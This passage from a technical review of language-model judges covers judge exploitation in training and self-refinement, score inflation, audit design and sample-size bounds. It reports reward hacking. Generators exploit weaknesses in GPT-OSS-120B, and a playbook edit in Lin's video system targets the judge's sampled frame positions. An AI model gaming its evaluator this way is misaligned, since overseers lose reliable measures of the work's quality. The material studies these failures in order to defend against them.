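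The stronger judge solved only part of the problem because the rubric was also flawed. Strong judges rated the trained model's answers higher when they used the rubric, but rated the original model's answers higher when they marked overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This is an example of the C(f) term, and adding judges from more companies doesn't help if they all use the same incomplete rubric.

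Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model fell about 22 points from its peak under ordinary training, and about 16 points when they ignored half the criteria. The panel derivation suggests why the improvement was only partial. Over many steps, the random halves average out to the full rubric, and the same judge marks them, so errors that run through the whole rubric remain.

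In all these studies, a stronger judge stands in for the reference standard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how that can fail. Liu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B mark a large set of answers and trained smaller judges to reproduce its marks. Some of these judges gave a score straight away, while the reasoning judges first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned by imitating the larger model's. Liu and colleagues then trained three generators against the small judges and tested them on 1,000 prompts not used in training.

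On these fresh prompts, most of the generators trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the highest possible score from their own judge. Their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Giving the judge a rubric for each prompt did not prevent it either, and neither did penalising divergence from the original model.

With reasoning judges, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising too, so an audit based on those two judges alone would have found little judge error. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the most successful generator, they found that it earned its scores by exploiting weaknesses in GPT-OSS-120B. The same approach also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, this 8-billion-parameter generator beat the baseline about 90%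 of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. The other two generators did much worse on that benchmark, so the effect depends on the model being trained as well as on the judge.

The usual way of validating a judge would not have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, the best non-reasoning judge with rubrics scored 89.7 and the larger reasoning judge scored 89.3. Generators trained against the reasoning judge learned to get high ratings from GPT-OSS-120B, but its ratings of generators trained against the non-reasoning judge fell.

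### A record from production

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running automatic prompt optimisation in a business, mostly on legal and commercial documents. It is one practitioner's case record, not a controlled study. The ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases each, and the pass rates come from single runs.

The jump in pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% mentioned at the start, with no gain in defect-finding precision, comes from this record. The judge compared the system's explanation of each contract problem with a human reviewer's, and it gave higher marks to explanations that used certain standard terms. The earlier prompt revisions gave no sign of this preference, but the optimiser found it and wrote a prompt that opened every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The exact size of the jump is uncertain. The suites in which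 a judge marked explanations had at most 19 cases, so 23.1% can only mean 3 out of 13, while 80.0% requires a total of 5, 10 or 15. The two figures apparently cover different numbers of cases.

Wahi also tried to repair a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The judge gave 4 for robustness to a service that would eventually crash because it never released memory, while a human expert gave it 1. In another case, the judge identified code that silently discarded every error but praised it as defensive programming. Wahi rewrote the judge's instructions four times, adding tighter definitions, caps on the score for known defects and a step-by-step check. The judge exactly matched the reference score on 25 of 54 code directories before these changes and on 23 to 25 after each one. A fifth change left the rubric alone but made the judge write its explanation before the score, and the matches rose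 to 28.

A difference of three directories is weak evidence for a conclusion about how to repair judges. The reference scores are also partly circular, because human engineers scored only 15 of the directories and a model tuned to their scores marked the other 39. Still, four reasonable rewrites in a row brought no visible improvement.

A judge adjusted to match human marks can overfit to them. After tuning on 15 directories, Wahi's judge matched the reference on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set. Some of that drop may be because a model labeled the remaining directories.

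Wahi's largest suite had 100 contract-editing cases. The optimiser worked on 81 and never saw the 19 held-out cases. After one optimisation run, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases (nine more passes) and by 10.5 points on the held-out cases (two more). Wahi presents this as evidence that the improvement generalises, and it does suggest that the prompt was not simply fitted to the 81 cases. But the same language model judge decided what counted as a pass in both groups, so a prompt fitted to that judge's systematic errors would have produced the same gains.

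## What happens round by round in iterative self-refinement

In self-refinement, a language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it, often several times. Its weights and general instructions stay the same, so each run changes only one answer. The main question is whether that answer improves by any standard other than the model's own.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its best-known form:

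1. The model writes a first answer.
2. The same model, under a different prompt, writes feedback that points to specific faults and suggests how to fix them.
3. The model rewrites the answer. Its prompt contains the task and every earlier answer and piece of feedback.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback signals that the answer is good enough or the loop reaches a limit, which was four rounds in these experiments.

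Madaan and colleagues tested iterative self-refinement on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used automatic measures where these existed, and otherwise used the preferences of GPT-4 or of people who compared outputs blind. For three of the tasks, the paper reports scores after each revision, averaged over the three models.

| Task | First answer | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
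|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Writing a sentence that uses up to 30 given concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

On mathematics problems, the loop gained at most 0.2 points. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, so it rarely identified a fault to correct. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source indicated whether the model's answer was wrong. The loop therefore depends on how well the model recognises its own faults, which varies by task.

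### Essays that improved mainly for the judge in the conversation

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's own scores with human scores from round to round, which the earlier experiments did not do. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, on 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of the model acted as the judge and another as the author, which rewrote each essay five times. The judge wrote feedback and gave scores from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, plus an overall score.

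The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds. That makes four combinations, so each model produced 92 sequences of essays. Pan and colleagues then compared three sets of scores:

- **The judge in the loop**, whose prompt included earlier essays and feedback.
- **A clean copy of the judge**, the same model with the same rubric, which saw one essay at a time and had no influence on the revisions.
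- **Human raters**, three for each essay, from a pool of 23 people with a background in the humanities. No rater saw two versions of the same essay from one sequence.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. On the revised essays, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones and then levelled off. The human scores stalled and fell at the last revision. The clean copy's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout.

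This comparison divides the gap into two parts:

in-loop score − human score = (in-loop score − clean-copy score) + (clean-copy score − human score)

The first bracket is the effect of the conversation on the judge, and the second is the judge's ordinary error on a single essay. With GPT-3.5, most of the gap was in the first bracket. Testing on a new batch of essays would not have revealed the conversation's effect, because the same kind of conversation would have inflated their scores too. Checking the judge against human marks on single essays would not have revealed it either, because the judge was about right on those.

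In one of the published GPT-3.5 sequences, the in-loop scores followed the text only loosely. The judge gave the original essay 5 for detail and asked for more vivid description. The first revision mostly reworded existing sentences, but the score rose to 8, then to 9 after the second revision. The author then returned the essay unchanged, and the score fell to 7. The judge's answers included some deliberate randomness, so a single sequence can't show how much of this movement came from the conversation.

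Sharing a context seemed to matter more than the length of the history. When the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the gap between in-loop and human scores was clear, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one of them saw more of the history than either did in the one-round pairing. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model playing both roles with the same context misreads the rubric in the same way each time.

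That explanation is still a hypothesis. Each combination had only 23 original essays, and finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another does not prove that the settings differ. The comparison between the in-loop judge and its clean copy is stronger evidence because it holds the model, rubric and essay fixed.

The effect was smaller for GPT-4. Its in-loop scores were above the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose in the later ones. For GPT-3.5, conventions was the only rubric item on which the judge and the humans both saw continued improvement. On the others, the improvement humans saw stopped after one revision or reversed in the last few. Conventions such as grammar have clearer rules than depth or style, which may leave less room for a shared misreading.

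The experiment shows that the conversation inflated the judge's scores. But it had no run in which the author revised without feedback, so it doesn't show whether the judge's advice caused the late fall in human scores.

### Translations that the translator scored higher each time

Scores can also diverge from quality without a shared history. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a loop in which the model saw only its latest output and feedback, and accepted a revision only if it scored the new version higher. They tested six models on translation and fewer on other tasks, for up to ten revisions.

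A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translation examples before the first revision and after the tenth, on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 means no errors.

| Model | Human score, first translation | Human score, after ten revisions | Model's own score, first translation | Model's own score, after ten revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
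| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.9 | −0.7 |

All three models ended up rating their own translations as nearly perfect, while the human scores barely changed. In one example, the source text describes mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which both it and the human scored −11. Two revisions later, the translation read "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 raised its score to 0, but the human again gave −11.

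The acceptance rule probably contributes to the rise. When a loop keeps only higher-scoring versions, its recorded score can never fall, even if the scores are pure noise. Suppose ten revisions changed nothing that mattered, and the scores of the original and each revision were independent draws from one normal distribution. The highest of the eleven scores would average about 1.6 standard deviations above the first. Rescoring the final translations with the same model would show how much of the rise came from this kind of noise.

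A preference for familiar style may also contribute. Xu and colleagues had the models paraphrase another system's translations. The paraphrases scored worse than the originals on an automatic measure, but the models tended to treat them as improvements. Revised translations also became more fluent and easier to understand, which can make a wrong translation look right.

The loop did improve outputs when the model could find their faults. On a task similar to the concept sentences in *Self-Refine*, GPT-3.5 included every required concept in only about 2% of its first drafts. That share rose to about 20% by the fifth revision and then levelled off, although the model's own estimate had risen much faster. Accurate feedback also helped. Xu and colleagues used an outside evaluator that had access to a correct translation. It told the models the place, type and severity of each error, but not the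 correction, and translation quality rose over five revisions by the automatic measure.

Larger models were less prone to this inflation. Among the Llama 2 models, the gap between self-assigned scores and the automatic measure levelled off after the fifth revision for the 70-billion-parameter version but kept growing for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

### Damage from rewriting alone

Revision can make work worse even without a judge's feedback. In Kim's loop for converting images of tables into HTML, average quality fell by the same amount with and without the judge's comments. On the financial tables, 44% of the drop occurred in the first of seven revisions.

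Individual tables changed much more than the averages did. By the end, 41.6% of the financial tables had become worse and 23.9% had become better. About one in eight financial tables lost more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 4.4% of the tables in the more varied documents. The judge's scores could reflect little of this, because it gave about 80% of all outputs at least 95 out of 100.

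A typical failure began with a section label that the first draft had correctly placed in an ordinary cell. The judge reported this as an error, and the generator turned the label into a heading across the whole table. Such losses also occurred without a specific complaint. When Kim restarted the loop from the original first drafts with only a general instruction to improve them, 17 of the 476 financial tables suffered a large loss. With a second version of the instruction, to keep the existing structure unless the image clearly showed a mistake, only 4 did. For the varied documents, the counts were 6 and 2 out of 272, too few to establish a difference.

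The instruction to preserve structure prevented damage but didn't raise average quality. This protection seemed to disappear when the judge's comments were added back. In a smaller test on 99 financial tables, 12 had a large loss with both the comments and the instruction, compared to 11 with the comments alone.

The average loss is less certain than these individual failures. It was 0.012 in the original run without comments, but it did not recur when Kim later ran similar loops. The result also varied by generator. In a check of five other models on 100 tables, one with poor first drafts gained about 0.09 over the loop, while one with good first drafts lost about 0.06.

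Speech synthesis shows another kind of gradual loss. In *Diagnose, Then Refine* (2026), an audio model diagnoses faults in synthetic speech so that the system can correct them. Over three rounds on neutral speech, the word error rate stayed at about 1.85, but similarity to the intended speaker's voice fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and then 0.60. The paper attributes this fall mainly to later rounds editing already generated audio instead of going back to the original, and possibly also to wrong diagnoses.

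Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, removed the judge. In their 12-turn conversations, each model saw only its previous output and a fixed instruction such as "Improve it". On programming problems, scored with unit tests, the strongest models did best on the first turn, when Claude Sonnet 4 passed 90% under one instruction. Pass rates then dropped quickly, often to nearly zero by the fourth turn. This is an extreme test, because after the first turn the model no longer had the problem statement and could easily drift away from it.

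In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy rose with repeated revision. Llama 3.1 8B answered 6.9% of a set of hard problems correctly on the first turn and 40.5% on the twelfth, averaged over several instructions. When the instruction was to explain each step in more detail, it finished at about 82%. The rise is surprisingly large for a small model that no longer had access to the question. A Gemini model with access to the correct answers marked the responses, and its errors may account for part of the rise. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every late revision does harm.

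### Criticism from a judge that can't see the requirements

Bad advice can do more damage than rewriting alone. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, separated the two effects by changing what the judge could see. Their main test covered 1,080 responses with 1,664 requirements from IFEval, a set of instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as a length limit or certain keywords.

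In one run, a "blind" judge saw the response but not the instruction, and in another, an "informed" judge saw both. In a control run, the model was told only to revise. In a fourth run, it received an exact list of the requirements it had failed, taken from the checking program. The revising model could always see the original instruction.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the test on GSM8K and on HaluEval, a set of questions with source passages. On HaluEval, the blind judge saw the question but not the source passage. For both sets, the exact report contained only the fact that an answer was wrong. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct after one round.

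| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact report of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 in response to the blind judge's comments. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the model broke the other 146 while making changes elsewhere.

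Responses got worse with each round of feedback from the blind judge. On 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. With the informed judge, the share rose by 4.8 points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third. When the model was told only to revise, the share reached about 91% after one round and ended at 89.9%.

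A judge that can't see the task at all is unusual, so Kumar and colleagues also tested a more realistic one, which saw the user's request but not the requirements on format and wording, as if a developer had put them in separate instructions. One round of its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8.0 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead of Gemini, feedback again lowered the IFEval score, by 9.2 points.

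On GSM8K, the instruction to revise did the most harm, turning 69 of 265 correct solutions into incorrect ones. Kumar and colleagues offer the interpretation that a model can check its work against an instruction by rereading it, but has nothing new to consult once it finishes a calculation, so pressure to revise leads it to change correct answers. On HaluEval, the blind judge did about as much harm as the bare instruction to revise, so the judge's comments may have added nothing.

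The accuracy of the complaints seems to have mattered more than the number of bits in the feedback. On the 300 IFEval responses, a bare score from 1 to 5 from the informed judge raised the share of requirements met by 3.6 points, written comments by 5.9, and the exact list of failures by 7.4, although that list could carry fewer bits than the judge's other lists of faults. In a related result from training against a judge without reference answers, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that making the judge commit to its own answer first cut its false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%.

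### Checking each revision before keeping it

One precaution against harmful rewrites is to compare each new version with the old one and stop when it is no better. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses this check in a loop. After each revision, the model that wrote it compares the two versions. The loop continues for up to ten rounds, but stops and returns the old version if the model prefers it.

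They compared this loop with one that revised without checking. After one or two rounds, GPT-4 preferred each loop's answers about equally often. With more rounds, it preferred the checked answers up to 72.5% of the time. But GPT-4 is another language model and could share the first judge's preferences. Only one task, finding the acronym for a title, had verified answers. The checked loop got 81.2% right, compared with 74.8% for answers written in a single attempt. This shows that the whole procedure helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of revising.

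The judge's decisions also became less reliable as the loop went on. Cayir and colleagues repeated each comparison ten times, randomising the order of the answers. The judge always repeated its earlier preference for the first revision over the original answer, but its agreement with its earlier choices fell to 80% within four revisions. When it compared the last accepted version with the rejected one that followed, agreement was near 50%, the level expected by chance.

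A check this weak can still help by ending the loop early. Suppose later revisions bring no improvement and the judge accepts each with probability one half. On average, the loop accepts one such revision before it stops, while an unchecked loop would run to its limit.

In Kim's experiments, stopping at the first version for which the judge reported no errors still lowered average quality on the financial tables by 0.016. Kim also simulated a rule that accepted a revision only if it beat the current version by a set margin. On those tables, the rule avoided a loss only at margins so large that it accepted no revisions. On the more varied documents, a margin of 20 points raised quality by 0.012, but Kim chose that margin after seeing the results.

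Lin (2026) reports that a flaw in a language model judge distorted a check in *Reels-RSI*, a system that writes short explainer videos as code. An agent rewrites the system's playbook, a set of general instructions for making videos, so that it also applies to new topics. The judge then compares videos made with the old and new playbooks.

The first rewrite won 11 of 12 votes on the four training topics and 8 of 12 on four held-out topics. Lin later found that in 81% of repeated comparisons, the judge chose whichever video it saw second. The voting procedure had put the new video second in two of every three votes. When the new video came first, it won 8 of 12 repeated votes on the training topics and 6 of 12 on the held-out topics, which is consistent with chance. The held-out topics had not revealed the problem because the same bias affected them.

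Lin also read the scripts and found that the new versions had dropped thirteen facts and added six. The judge saw only still frames and a summary of the storyboard, so it could not easily have noticed these changes. One proposed playbook edit included an instruction to vary the camera position between the points at 30%, 60% and 92% of each scene, exactly where the judge's still frames were taken. Lin removed that wording before adopting the new playbook.

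With the voting corrected, a second rewrite won all four training topics but only two of the four held-out ones. On a separate score that combined the judge's rubric with automatic checks, the rewrite gained 3.4 points on the training topics and lost 2.7 on the held-out ones. The automatic rule would have accepted the rewrite, but Lin did not apply it. Four topics are too few to measure the difference precisely, and Lin ran no study of human preferences.

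### Exploiting the judge or damaging the work

When the reference score falls while the judge's score holds steady or rises, exploitation is one possible cause among several. Two measurements help to tell them apart. Scoring the same outputs with a copy of the judge that has not seen the conversation shows whether the conversation inflated the scores. Running the loop again without the judge's comments shows how much rewriting alone harms the outputs.

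Pan and colleagues made the first measurement and found substantial inflation. Kumar and colleagues made the second and found that the source of damage depended on the task. In their IFEval result, the model followed wrong advice rather than finding a way to please the judge, so this is not exploitation in the usual sense. Kim's loop provided both measurements because its judge never saw the history. Most of the damage there came from rewriting. The clearest case of exploitation is Lin's edit about the sampled frames, which a person caught before it took effect.

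For each loop, the table shows when the judge's scores diverged from the reference standard. If the experimenters didn't track those scores, it shows when quality began to fall.

| Work revised | Rounds | When they parted | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks in *Self-Refine* | 3 | Quality was still rising at the end | Automatic measures and preferences |
| Essays, GPT-3.5 | 5 | Judge's scores rose above human scores after revision began; human scores fell in round 5 | Three human raters per essay |
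| Essays, GPT-4 | 5 | Gap in the middle rounds; human scores rose later | Three human raters per essay |
| Translations, GPT-4 | 10 | Apart from the start; the gap grew from 8 to 15 points | One human rater |
| Programs, with no judge | 11 | Quality fell after the first draft for the strongest models | Unit tests |
| Financial tables | 7 | Quality fell from round 1 | Comparison with the correct table |
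| Synthetic speech | 3 | Voice similarity fell from round 2 | Automatic measures |
| IFEval responses, blind judge | 3 | Quality fell from round 1 | Program that checks each requirement |
| Explainer-video playbook | 2 | Round 1 gain disappeared after correcting for position; round 2 gain did not hold on new topics | Corrected votes by the same judge, plus a count of facts |
| Answers in *Refine-n-Judge* | Up to 10 | Unknown; the judge was near chance when it stopped | GPT-4's preference; correct acronyms for one task |

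None of the bounds on reuse predicts these turning points. Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of about 0.06 for an average over 476 tables, but the error is the same for a first draft and a seventh, so it can't be used to tell which is better. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to reward models have a peak, but finding it requires reference scores and a measure of how far the outputs have moved from the original distribution. None of these self-refinement studies measured that distance.

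A simple calculation from Kumar and colleagues' counts explains more, although it is not a result they report. Let p be the share of requirements that a response already meets. Let f be the chance that a revision fixes a failed requirement, and b the chance that it breaks one already met. A round then helps on average only if (1 − p)f is greater than pb, or

p < f / (f + b)

On IFEval, the model told only to revise had an f of about 0.37 and a b of about 0.04, which puts the break-even point at 90%. With the blind judge, f was about 0.34 and b about 0.24, which puts it at 59%. Starting accuracy was 84%, between the two, so revision alone improved the responses and the blind judge's advice made them worse. On GSM8K, the break-even point for revision alone was about 55%, far below the starting accuracy of 88%. The same reasoning fits Kim's finding that the loop helped a generator with poor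 first drafts and hurt one with good first drafts.

If f and b stayed constant, quality would move steadily towards the break-even point without reversing. Quality can therefore rise and then fall, as in some of the GPT-3.5 essay scores, only if the rates change from round to round. This could happen if early revisions fix the easiest faults, leaving later revisions with little to fix but still able to do damage. A developer can estimate both rates only by applying the reference standard to the same work before and after a revision. Estimates from round 1 may no longer hold by round 5.

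## How to keep part of the evaluation independent

A developer can keep some reference scores out of the feedback loop by splitting the evaluation in two. A feedback judge scores and criticises the generator's output every round, in as much detail as helps the generator. A separate audit measures some versions against the reference standard, and nobody uses its results to steer the generator. Even if the feedback judge's scores become badly inflated, the audit is no less reliable.

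### What has to be separate

| Kept out of the feedback loop | Loss it guards against |
|---|---|
| Items | The sampling gap |
| Judge | Errors peculiar to the feedback judge |
| Rubric | Faults in the criteria, which every judge that applies them repeats |
| Conversation history | Leniency that comes from seeing earlier drafts and criticism |
| People who see the results | Audit results that reach the generator through a developer's decisions |

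An audit that shares any of these with the loop can miss the corresponding loss. Mahmoud and colleagues gave their training judge and their panel the same rubrics, so comparing the two scores could not reveal the fault in the rubric. Judges that compared answers without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained against the strong judge on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards.

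Removing the conversation history only requires a clean copy of the judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), which concerns judges that see other agents' output alongside the answer, recommends comparing verdicts with and without that output and checking both against answers of known quality. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) adds that the judge shouldn't know which version is new, and that developers should keep at least one measure that doesn't use a judge, such as whether people click on a link.

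The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tests every new version of a model as its developers submit it. In one setting, the system accepts every version and sends the real test result to an email address the developers can't access.

Human marks also stop being an independent check once an optimiser uses them. In an early prototype, Wahi had a language model rewrite a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. The optimiser removed what the judge was supposed to grade against, and the judge returned prose with no ratings. The missing ratings counted as 3s, which were closer to the human average than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 even though the judge no longer worked.

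### How many labelled items an audit needs

Suppose the developer wants the audit's average to be within 0.05 of the true reference-standard score, with 95% confidence. For one audit, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same number as for any other first test:

ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 738 items

Now suppose the developer audits ten successive versions on the same items and learns only whether each one passed. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, count the possible versions as a branching tree, with one first version, two second versions and so on up to 512 tenth versions, which makes 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, in all. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among them gives

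ln(2 × 1,023 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 2,124 items

If the pass mark is 0.80, the developer can be 95% confident that every version that passes has a true score of at least 0.75.

If each audit uses new items, earlier results reveal nothing about the next set. For all ten audits to hold together with 95% confidence, each gets a tenth of the error allowance:

10 × ln(2 × 10 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 10 × 1,199 = 11,990 items

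Ten sets of 738 would be enough if each audit needed 95% confidence individually, but the chance that at least one of the ten misses the true value by more than the allowed error could then be as high as 40%.

An audit that triggers changes is feedback. The figure of 2,124 accounts for this only if the developer learns nothing beyond the pass/fail results. If each audit also reveals the exact share of correct answers, the ten audits need about 18,400 items, and buying new items for each audit becomes cheaper. If a developer reads the failed answers and edits the prompt, none of these figures applies to later audits on the same items.

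Two other arrangements need only 1,199 items for ten audits. The developer can withhold every result until the run is over, so that no version depends on an earlier audit. Or the developer can replace the set after the first pass, as Renggli and colleagues suggest. Every earlier result on that set is then a fail, so, as with the Generic Holdout, the set needs no more items than it would for testing ten versions fixed in advance. Their system releases the used set to the developers as development data, which recovers some of its cost.

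These figures count items, which is the right measure when each item has a stored answer key or a program that checks it. When people have to mark every new answer, the comparison changes:

| Ten audits, with 95% confidence that all ten hold | Different items | Answers marked if people mark each version |
|---|---|---|
| One set, results withheld until the end | 1,199 | 11,990 |
| One reused set, pass or fail | 2,124 | 21,240 |
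| New items each time | 11,990 | 11,990 |
| One reused set, exact averages | About 18,400 | About 184,000 |

For essays or reports, reusing questions can nearly double the human work, because people have to mark the larger set ten times. New questions are the better choice if they are easy to obtain. Even a single audit takes a long time when marking is careful, since 738 answers at five minutes each take about 62 hours.

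The same audit also estimates the judge error to within just over 0.05, if the feedback judge marks many thousands of fresh answers too.

Measuring an improvement takes more data than measuring a score. The difference between two right-or-wrong marks runs from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single mark, so one comparison requires four times as many items, or about 2,952. Renggli and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed when the two versions mostly give the same answers, because items with identical answers need no labels. If at most 10% of the answers change, about 2,200 labels are enough to measure a gain to within one percentage point with 99.99% confidence. This helps with classification and short answers, but less with long answers, because rewriting a prompt changes the wording of almost all of them.

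Feng and colleagues, who include staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, wanted smaller test sets for medical software, where labelled data are scarce. Dividing the error allowance equally among possible histories gives most of it to histories that never happen. Their methods give more of it to likely histories and, after a version passes, transfer its share to later tests. A developer who expected every version to pass could test each at the full 5% level, but the first failure would rule out approving any later version. In their experiments, these methods approved substantially more good changes than equal division did while controlling the error rate. REUSE and the Ladder rely on similar counts of possible histories, but they protect the set whose feedback guides the loop and do not correct the judge's errors.

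### How independent a second judge is

Developers often replace the human markers with a second language model, but language models share many errors, and training can link a judge even more closely to the model it judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained small "student" models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge pairs of students on two public benchmarks.

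Their leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student. Suppose one judge gives its student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so the first judge's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage for the two students in a pair. The table shows the results for students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the source models.

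| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

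An audit judge with a different name from the feedback judge can therefore still favour the generator. The last row may overstate the benefit of distance, because its judges were older, weaker models whose verdicts may have been noisier. Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, even when each judged its own student. The score compares two judges with each other, so it doesn't show which was closer to the truth.

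The judges could recognise their students only at about the rate of chance, so their preference did not depend on recognition. But the answers carried traces of their source, since a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style to remove these traces, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

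Leakage also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% when the student learned to reproduce the large model's answers, 5.2% when it learned from the large model's preferences between answers, and −2.7% when it only saw a few examples in its prompt. The last result is mildly reassuring for loops that revise prompts, but no judge selected the prompts over many rounds, which is how such a loop becomes fitted to a judge's preferences.

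*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) describes how the same problem can spread through a whole field. Search and question-answering systems increasingly use a language model judge as a component, for example to reorder documents before writing an answer. Dietz accepts that the gains are real. When a judge called UMBRELA was used to reorder the results of systems entered in a 2024 research competition, several of the systems did better under human assessment.

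An evaluation becomes less independent when the judge ranking the systems is similar to one built into them. Researchers first show that the judge agrees with people on systems that don't contain it. Developers then build the judge into new systems because it improves them. The earlier finding no longer applies to these systems, because their scores partly reflect access to the judge's own signal. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a keyword-search method, which would give BM25 a perfect score.

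Dietz argues that using several judges doesn't solve this, because developers can build those judges into their systems too. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that using judges from different model families doesn't solve it either, because they share much of their training data, and that varying the judge's prompt changes the wording but not the signal. Dietz recommends checking the judge against fresh human judgments of current systems in every evaluation cycle, and basing the evaluation on human-written material that a model couldn't work out from the question, such as lists of facts a good answer should contain.

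This short position paper draws on earlier studies and doesn't measure how quickly agreement with people declines. Its argument is also stronger for a field than for one developer, who can keep an audit judge out of the system. Human marks aren't permanently safe either, because a system can overfit to stored ones, as Wahi's judge did. The protection comes from marking done after the system is finished.

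### How much a judge can reduce the human marking

A judge might still make human audits cheaper. In the usual method, the judge marks a large number of answers, people mark a small random sample of answers that the judge has also marked, and the sample supplies a correction:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the small set

The correction removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how many human labels this can save. They proved that even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the number of labels needed for a given precision can't fall below

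(1 − ρ²) × the number needed without the judge

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true marks. They then proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, so the judge can at best halve the labels. The result needs these conditions:

- The true marks and the judge's verdicts are both right or wrong.
- People label a simple random sample, and the estimate must be unbiased without using a detailed model of when the judge errs.
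- The judge's verdicts match the true marks at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers are correct.

The last condition explains the limit. If a system fails on 10% of questions and the judge misjudges at least 10% of them, the judge's mistakes are at least as common as the failures it is supposed to find.

In the best case, 369 human labels would give as precise an estimate as 738, but the saving is usually smaller. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and the judge correctly marks 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Then ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the human labels, is 0.26, and the developer still needs 543 labels for the same precision. Dorner and colleagues tested strong models as judges on a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, and the possible saving stayed below half except when the judges marked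 a much weaker model.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any labels. For every rate from 50% up to just below 100%, there is a case where the judge has no bias and still saves none. A judge that agrees with the true marks 90% of the time can also be biased by 10 points in either direction, so without further information it can reliably rank only versions that differ by more than 20 points.

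The limit is looser when checking an answer is easier than producing it. With the correction method above, the number of human labels needed could fall to a quarter if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator. But in a feedback loop, the judge's advantage shrinks as the generator improves. The judge's error also changes with each revision, so each audited version needs its own human labels.

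### Reporting a score after a search

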